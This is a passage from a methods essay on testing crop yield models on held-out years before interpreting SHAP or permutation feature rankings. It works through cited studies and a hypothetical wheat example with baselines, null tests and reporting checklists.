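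The models learn too little to support most claims about what makes a good year. The highest anomaly correlation in the table, 0.18, corresponds to about 3% of the variance in anomalies. SHAP values divide up the variation in a model's predictions. If most of that variation is between regions, the top-ranked features will mostly be the ones the model uses to distinguish productive regions from poor ones. Weather features can rank high for this reason alone, because climate also differs between regions.

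### Whether a better split gives a better ranking

A less inflated test score does not guarantee a more accurate ranking. The clearest evidence comes from *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment on maize yields simulated with an earlier version of LPJmL. Because the yields came from a simulator, the researchers knew which processes produced them. They subtracted each location's trend so that regional averages could not inflate the scores.

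The data contained about 1.5 million harvests from 54 years. The 37 features covered monthly temperature, rainfall and solar radiation from three months before sowing to seven months after, along with measures of extreme weather such as the number of unusually warm days. Sweet and colleagues trained random forests with identical settings and divided the data into 20 parts in six ways: at random, by year, by latitude, by location, by location and year together, and by clusters of similar climate. They also excluded the last six years and two regions from the whole procedure.

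The forest had an R² of 0.82 on randomly chosen test rows. Its R² was only 0.57 for regions left out of training, 0.43 for years left out, and 0.40 when both the region and the year were new. With yields from a second simulator, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.25. Each simulator uses the same rules every year, so a change in how crops respond to weather can't explain the drop. It must come from what the random test rows shared with the training rows, or from unfamiliar weather in the new years and regions.

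Sweet and colleagues then calculated permutation importance on the test rows of each split. Validation by year gave lower scores than random validation but nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Splitting by climate changed the ranking much more, and its correlation with the ranking from random validation was 0.71.

The two rankings differed most on solar radiation in the third month before sowing. Under random validation, it ranked fifth of the 37 features, above radiation in any month when the maize was growing. With climate clusters, it fell to the bottom third, and radiation in the third month after sowing ranked fifth. The second ranking is more plausible, since sunlight drives growth in the simulator only once there is a crop. Earlier sunlight can have some effect by drying or warming the soil, so its true importance may not be zero, and the study has no exact true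 ranking to compare with.

A further test supports the climate-based ranking. Sweet and colleagues removed all three weather features for the third month before sowing and retrained the forest. The retrained model did slightly worse in validation on the training years but slightly better on new regions in new years. If those features had been as important as the random ranking implied, removing them should have made the predictions for new regions and years worse.

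The random split produced the less plausible ranking, but its feature importances varied least between the 20 parts because each part contained the same mixture of years and climates. A researcher who uses this variation to measure uncertainty would therefore have the most confidence in the ranking from the random split.

The forests differed little between splits. Each was trained on about 95% of the data, and their internal importances, which don't depend on test rows, were nearly identical. The ranking changed because the researchers tested the forests on different data. When they held out a climate cluster, the forest had to predict for conditions absent from its training data, and features that had helped only through chance correlations in the training climates no longer reduced the error. Weather differs much less between years than between climates, which may be why holding out years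 barely changed the ranking.

The ranking may also have changed because some features are correlated. Shuffling correlated features can create impossible rows, such as a season with frost days but no freezing temperatures, and Hooker and Mentch had shown that such rows can distort permutation importance. Shuffling within a climate cluster creates fewer of them. Sweet and colleagues tested this explanation by combining within-cluster shuffling with random validation. The ranking stayed close to the original one from random validation, so impossible rows probably did not cause the change. The researchers could not rule out that early radiation predicts well across the world but poorly within any one climate.

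Clustering by climate has its own weaknesses. The researchers did not put the features on a common scale before clustering, so features with larger values had more influence on the clusters. The method also tests whether a relationship holds across climates, which is not quite the same as whether it will hold next year. Holding out years can matter more for other explanations. In the North American maize trials, for instance, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi found that random splits overstated how well their explanation of the genetic response carried over to new data.

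In a second experiment, Sweet and colleagues used each split to choose the forests' settings and features as well as to test the forests. On new regions in new years, forests built with splits by year or by climate had a median R² of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for random splits. Splitting by year improved the predictions, but the first feature selected was always rainfall in the third month after sowing, the same as with random splits. With splits by climate or latitude, the first feature was radiation in the second month. The forests built with splits by location predicted so poorly that Sweet and colleagues declined to interpret their rankings.

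They did not test SHAP. SHAP values don't use outcomes, so changing the test data can affect a SHAP ranking only by changing the rows or the model being explained. In the first experiment, the forests were almost the same for every split, and each split tested every row. SHAP rankings averaged over all the rows would therefore probably have changed much less than the permutation rankings did, and early radiation might have stayed near the top even with climate clusters. The choice of split would affect SHAP rankings more in the second experiment, where it determined which features the forests used.

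## What to check before interpreting a feature ranking

When a SHAP ranking is meant to support a claim about the world, researchers should test the model on new data before they chart the ranking. Someone who has already seen a plausible ranking has a motive to adjust the tests until the model passes. But a researcher can draw a SHAP chart within minutes of fitting a model, before running any such test. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, an introduction for medical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) openly rank the features of a heart disease model without setting aside test data, and they warn readers not to draw clinical conclusions from the examples.

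The eight steps below follow that order. To illustrate them, suppose a researcher has wheat yields for 100 regions from 2005 to 2024, with 30 features, including soil, monthly weather and the calendar year. The researcher suspects that June rain drives yields and plans to check this with XGBoost and SHAP.

### 1. Write down the claim and the years it covers

"June rain drives yields" could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

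| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model relies on June rain more than on any other feature | SHAP values for the fitted model |
| June rain helps to predict yields in coming seasons | Good predictions in later years that get worse without accurate rain data |
| More rain in June raises yields | An experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions |

A researcher who makes only the first claim can go straight to the SHAP values. For the other claims, the first step is to state the population the claim is about. This is the first item in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for science based on machine learning. Kapoor and colleagues note that articles often leave the population unclear. With yearly data, it includes years as well as places.

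Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish claims about a fitted model from claims about a learning algorithm. Testing one fitted model over five years shows how well that model's accuracy holds up, while refitting it every year tests the algorithm and how the researcher uses it. A SHAP chart describes one fitted model, so the researcher decides to test a single model and writes down the claim that June rain helps the model predict yields in these regions after 2019.

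### 2. Count the years and remove copied rows

A file covering 100 regions over 20 years should have 2,000 rows, but this one has 2,100. The researcher finds that it contains two versions of the 2011 harvest, each from a different agency. A random split could put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, as happened on a larger scale in the Punjab study.

The 2,000 remaining rows are not 2,000 independent observations. If all regions share 40% of the variance in yields within a year, the number of independent rows that would give an equally precise estimate for a feature with one national value per year is

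2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.4) ≈ 49

Even this is optimistic, because such a feature still has only 20 distinct values. Successive years may also be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, 20 years determine an average about as precisely as 11 independent years would.

Some years' values may be estimates rather than observations. In *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, only 14 of Sierra Leone's 25 annual rice yields are official figures. The yields for 2022 to 2024 are estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so the study checks its forecasts against estimates in three of its seven test years.

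### 3. Choose the split and lock the final years

The claim concerns years after training, so the test years must come last. The researcher holds out 2020–2024 and uses 2005–2019 for everything else. To choose features and settings, the researcher trains on 2005–2012 and predicts 2013, then extends the training data one year at a time, predicting the next year each time, until the predicted year is 2019. The researcher then fits the chosen model once to all 15 years and scores it once on 2020–2024. For a claim about what happened between 2005 and 2024, the researcher would use leave-one-year-out validation instead, and for a claim about new regions, the researcher would hold out regions.

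Data preparation also has to use only the training years. If the researcher calculates each region's normal rainfall from all 20 years, the test years affect the features. The Sierra Leone study calculates normal rainfall from 2000–2017 only, and its code stops with an error if a crop figure from the forecast year reaches the model. Kapoor and colleagues describe a review that found inflated results from a similar mistake in 21 papers on premature birth, all of which had added extra cases to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

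Features should also be selected without data from the test period. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a SHAP study of live births after fertility treatment, used a test on later patients as well as a random split. It repeated feature selection and training on 6,166 treatment cycles from 2019 to 2022, then tested the model on 1,607 cycles from January 2023 to June 2024. Keeping features chosen with the later patients' data would have made the test less independent.

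*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends nested cross-validation as a minimum when a dataset is too small to set any part aside. An outer loop scores the model on data it has not seen, and an inner loop tunes it on the rest. With yearly data, both loops have to split the rows by year. The Sierra Leone study doesn't tune its models at all, because a search using 18 or fewer training years would mostly select settings that fit noise.

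Locking five years is a judgement. More test years would make the test more reliable but leave the model less to learn from.

### 4. Compare the model with baselines, year by year

Before looking at the held-out years, the researcher prepares two models. Model A uses all 30 features. Model B uses the calendar year, each region's past average and six weather features chosen using only 2005–2019 data. There are also two baselines: one predicts each region's past average, and the other extends its past trend. The table shows mean squared errors.

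| Year | Regional average | Regional trend | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2022 (drought) | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| 2023 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2024 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| All five years | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

If the yields in the test years have a total variance of 10, the pooled R² is at least 0.90 in every column, including the two baselines. Most of that variance is between regions. Skill on anomalies is 1 minus the ratio of each column's error to the error of the regional average. It is 0.15 for the trend, 0.16 for Model A and 0.32 for Model B, so Model A has learned almost nothing beyond the trend.

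Yet Model A beats the trend in four years out of five, which sounds impressive. If a model is no better than its baseline and the years are independent, each year is like a coin toss. There are 32 equally likely sequences of five wins and losses. Five of them contain exactly four wins and one contains five, so

P(at least four wins) = 6/32 = 19%

P(five wins) = 1/32 = 3%

Model A's record could easily be luck, and its one loss was large enough to cancel most of its gains. Model B won all five years, but the researcher tried two models, which raises the chance of at least one perfect record by luck to as much as 6%.

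Five years are also too few to recognise many good models.

| Result over five years | Model no better than its baseline | Model that wins 70% of years | Model that wins 90% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four wins | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| Five wins | 3% | 17% | 59% |

Counting wins ignores their size, but a test that uses the sizes is still limited by the 32 possible combinations of signs for five differences, unless it assumes something about how the differences are distributed. The years also may not be independent, since a baseline whose trend is too flat can lose every year for that reason alone.

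The Sierra Leone study shows why the individual years matter. Its climate model beat the persistence forecast over the seven years as a whole, but that advantage came entirely from 2019 and 2023. The climate model's error was 171 kilograms per hectare in 2019, compared with 789 for persistence, and 33 in 2023, compared with 601. Persistence failed in 2019 because it repeated the collapse of 2018. The climate model did worse than persistence in 2018, and for the other four years together, the published figures imply typical errors of about 205 for the climate model and 203 for persistence.

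A model should have to beat the strongest simple forecast available, because the choice of baseline can determine whether it appears to do well. In the same study, a random forest trained on crop statistics had an error of 469, which was lower than the error from averaging the previous three years (525) but higher than the error from persistence (428).

### 5. If the model fails, use SHAP only for diagnosis

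Model A has not shown skill beyond the trend, so the researcher doesn't publish its ranking as a list of what drives yields. SHAP can still help explain the failure in 2022. For example, loss-based SHAP values, which divide the model's error among its features, might show that the hot-days feature reduced the error in the other four years but greatly increased it in the 2022 drought.

The model may have failed in 2022 because that year had more hot days than any training year, so it had no similar cases to learn from, or because the effect of heat had changed. The researcher can compare errors in regions whose number of hot days was within the training range with errors in regions outside it. If the errors are large only outside the range, unfamiliar weather is the more likely cause. If they are just as large within it, the researcher should look for something the features don't record, such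 as a ban on irrigation.

The researcher can then report that Model A relied on hot days and that this made its 2022 predictions worse. Model A's ranking may still be right. For example, a pest that lowers every harvest equally would make the predictions wrong without changing the order of the features. The researcher would need evidence about the cause to show this. If the researcher repairs the model, the 2025 harvest will be its next real test, because the locked years have now influenced its design.

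Lundberg and colleagues used loss-based SHAP values to find real faults in hospital data, which supports using them for diagnosing model failures. Withholding the ranking is a judgement about where the burden of proof should lie.

### 6. If the model passes, test the ranking

Model B has passed the test, though not by a wide margin. The researcher computes SHAP values for the 500 rows from 2020–2024, with the training rows as background. The chart then shows how Model B uses its features under the conditions in which it was tested.

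The researcher also calculates permutation importance on the same 500 rows, to see which features improved the predictions.

The researcher measures how stable the ranking is by drawing 15 training years at random with replacement, taking all the rows from each, and repeating the feature selection, fitting and ranking. Resampling can't expose a chance association that holds in most of the years.

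For that the researcher needs a null test, which shows what rankings look like when weather and yields are unrelated:

1. Subtract each region's trend from its yields. Otherwise, a feature and the yields could look related only because both rise over time.
2. Shuffle the yields between training years in whole blocks. For example, the weather of 2008 might be paired with the yields of 2015, with every region keeping its own yield.
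3. Repeat the feature selection, tuning and fitting, compute the SHAP importances and record the largest.
4. Do this 999 times and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest importance is at least the observed one) / 1,000

The observed importance has to come from a model fitted to detrended yields in the same way as the models fitted after each shuffle. The test uses the largest importance from each shuffle because the researcher chose which feature to write about after seeing the ranking.

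In the earlier example of 30 unrelated features and 20 years, one feature had an accidental correlation of 0.5 with yield. If the features are independent, at least one of the 30 reaches 0.5 in about half of all shuffles, so the null test shows that a correlation this large is not unusual.

Shuffling individual rows instead of whole years would produce far too many false positives, because it destroys the similarity between regions in the same year and so makes chance associations much weaker in the shuffled data than in the real data. With 100 regions, 20 years and 40% shared variance, one unrelated national feature tested this way would be significant at the 5% level about 76% of the time.

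If successive years are related, random shuffling also makes chance results look significant too often. The researcher can instead shift the series of yields by one or more years, moving those at the end to the beginning. But 15 training years allow only 15 positions, including the original, so p can't fall below 1/15, or about 7%.

For Model B, the results might look like this.

| Feature | SHAP importance (t/ha) | Permutation importance | Resamples with the feature in the top three | p in the null test |
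|---|---|---|---|---|
| June rain | 0.31 | 0.30 | 94% | 0.03 |
| July hot days | 0.22 | 0.15 | 81% | 0.24 |
| April humidity | 0.20 | −0.01 | 78% | 0.31 |

June rain passes every check. July hot days improved the predictions, but shuffled data often produce an importance just as large. This test is strict for features below the top one, because it compares them with the largest importance in each shuffle. April humidity changes the predictions almost as much as July hot days do, but doesn't make them more accurate. A SHAP chart alone would have shown all three as the model's leading drivers of yield.

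Sarpong and Commey describe checks based on shuffled outcomes as necessary but not sufficient, and the same is true of the null test here. Passing it suggests that some link with yields exists, but not that the features are ranked correctly or that rain is the cause. The argument for shuffling whole years is based more on arithmetic than on trials with real crop models.

### 7. Forecast the explanation for a later year

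Before the 2025 harvest, the researcher publishes a dated forecast of what an explanation built only from 2025 data should look like. This prevents the researcher from deciding afterwards which similarities count.

A more precise forecast is a harder test because it is less likely to be right by chance. If signs and ranks were random, a forecast that June rain will have a positive effect and the highest importance of the three features would be right one time in six. A forecast of all three signs and the full order would be right one time in 48.

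The researcher should also state in the forecast when the test won't count. If every region gets close to its normal June rain in 2025, the researcher can learn little from the harvest about the effect of rain, however many regions report. The forecast should therefore include a minimum spread, set in advance, for the regions' departures from normal June rain.

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi ran such a test on maize and found an explanation that was stable within a period but recurred poorly in later years. This is good evidence that the test can reveal something the other checks do not, but it comes from one crop programme. How much agreement to require is a matter of judgement.

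### 8. Report what a reader needs to judge the ranking

For Model B, a few sentences would be enough:

XGBoost, trained on 2005–2019 and tested once on 2020–2024, predicted yields more accurately than each region's trend in all five years and reduced the squared error by 20%. A second model did not reliably beat the trend. June rain ranks first by interventional TreeSHAP values, calculated for the test rows with the training rows as background. The order of the other features is unclear from these data, and the analysis does not show that rain causes higher yields.

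The last sentence follows Günther and colleagues, who argue that whoever provides an explanation should say what readers can and can't conclude from it. Mentioning the second model lets readers allow for the extra chance of a lucky result.

### How published guidance compares

No single checklist covers all of these steps. Sarpong and Commey list ten items for studies that use methods such as SHAP, which they present as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. *REFORMS* (2024), the published version of the checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, has 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives 27 items for reporting prediction models in medicine.

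| Check | Sarpong and Commey | Kapoor and colleagues | Collins and colleagues | Main support for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its years | Only the output to be explained | Population of the claim | Population, purpose and dates | Judgement |
| Find copied or related rows | No | Yes | Differences between clusters such as hospitals | Evidence |
| Describe the split and tuning | No | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
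| Compare with baselines | No | Yes | Only if the study compares models | Evidence, but the pass mark is a judgement |
| Limit SHAP to diagnosis after a failure | No | No | No | Judgement |
| State the SHAP variant and background data | Yes | No | No | Mathematics |
| Test the ranking's stability and run a null test | Yes, but not by year | No | No | Calculation and simulations |
| Test the explanation in a later year | No | Asks for evidence that findings generalise | No | One maize programme |

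A study could therefore complete the attribution checklist without reporting a held-out score, or complete the medical one without saying how it calculated its SHAP values. Collins and colleagues ask authors to say where readers can find a protocol and registration, or to state that none exists. This item would suit the written forecast in step 7. Their checklist covers only reporting, not how to evaluate a model, and they refer readers to a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging quality. PROBAST+AI's analysis section covers sample size, validation strategy, leakage and overfitting, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

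Medical guidance is clearer about how to split the data. *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*, a systematic review, quotes guidance that calls a random split "an inefficient form of internal validation". Four of the studies it reviewed used one. Another developed its model on cases from October 2019 to January 2020 and tested it at the same hospitals in the last months of 2020. The review counts this as external validation, whereas the guidance cited in *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* places a test on later data between internal and external validation. Both rank a test on later data above a random split. For crops, a later period may contain only one or two seasons, so such a test may still be weak.

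### No agreed threshold for skill

Critics can object that step 4 needs a pass mark and nobody has agreed on one. Model B reduced the trend's squared error by 20%, but it isn't obvious that this is enough, or that 10% would have been too little.

Some outcomes are hard to predict however good the model, so a fixed R² cutoff wouldn't solve this. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* cites research that found strong limits to predicting social outcomes, even with complex models and large datasets. Comparing a model with a baseline partly allows for such limits, because they affect the accuracy of both.

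The standard a model must meet can also depend on how the claim will be used. In medicine, *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that validation should match a model's intended use and consequences instead of "a universal minimum standard". The Sierra Leone study recommends that the government use free satellite data to monitor rainfall in May and June for early warning of a poor harvest. Seven forecasts may be enough to justify that, because a false alarm would do little harm, but they would be weak grounds for moving the fertiliser budget into irrigation.

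Any skill threshold is still partly arbitrary. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the threshold before they look at the held-out years and reporting the gain in skill beside the feature ranking, so that readers can apply a stricter threshold if they want.

### Short records

The other objection is that these steps would rule out most studies of yearly data, and a power calculation supports it. If a model truly beats its baseline in 70% of years, a test based on the number of winning years, at the 5% significance level, needs about 37 test years to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Few crop datasets cover 37 years in total, including those used for training.

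If the claim concerns the past, leave-one-year-out validation gives more test years, but it does not show that the model can forecast. With 20 years, a model needs at least 15 wins to pass at the 5% level, and a model with a true win rate of 70% would pass only about 42% of the time. This calculation treats the years as independent, although the 20 models share most of their training data.

Researchers can also combine results from several countries. Kallenberg and colleagues tested each algorithm on maize in 36 countries, which gives far more evidence than five years in one place, provided the countries don't all share the same good and bad seasons. These results mainly support a claim about the algorithm. A feature ranking from one country's model would still depend on that country's few seasons.

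If neither option is available, the researcher can make a smaller claim. A SHAP ranking from a short record can describe the model accurately and help the researcher choose which feature to study in a field trial. Lowering the standard of proof would let through more chance findings, which readers couldn't tell from real ones, without adding any information about the harvests.
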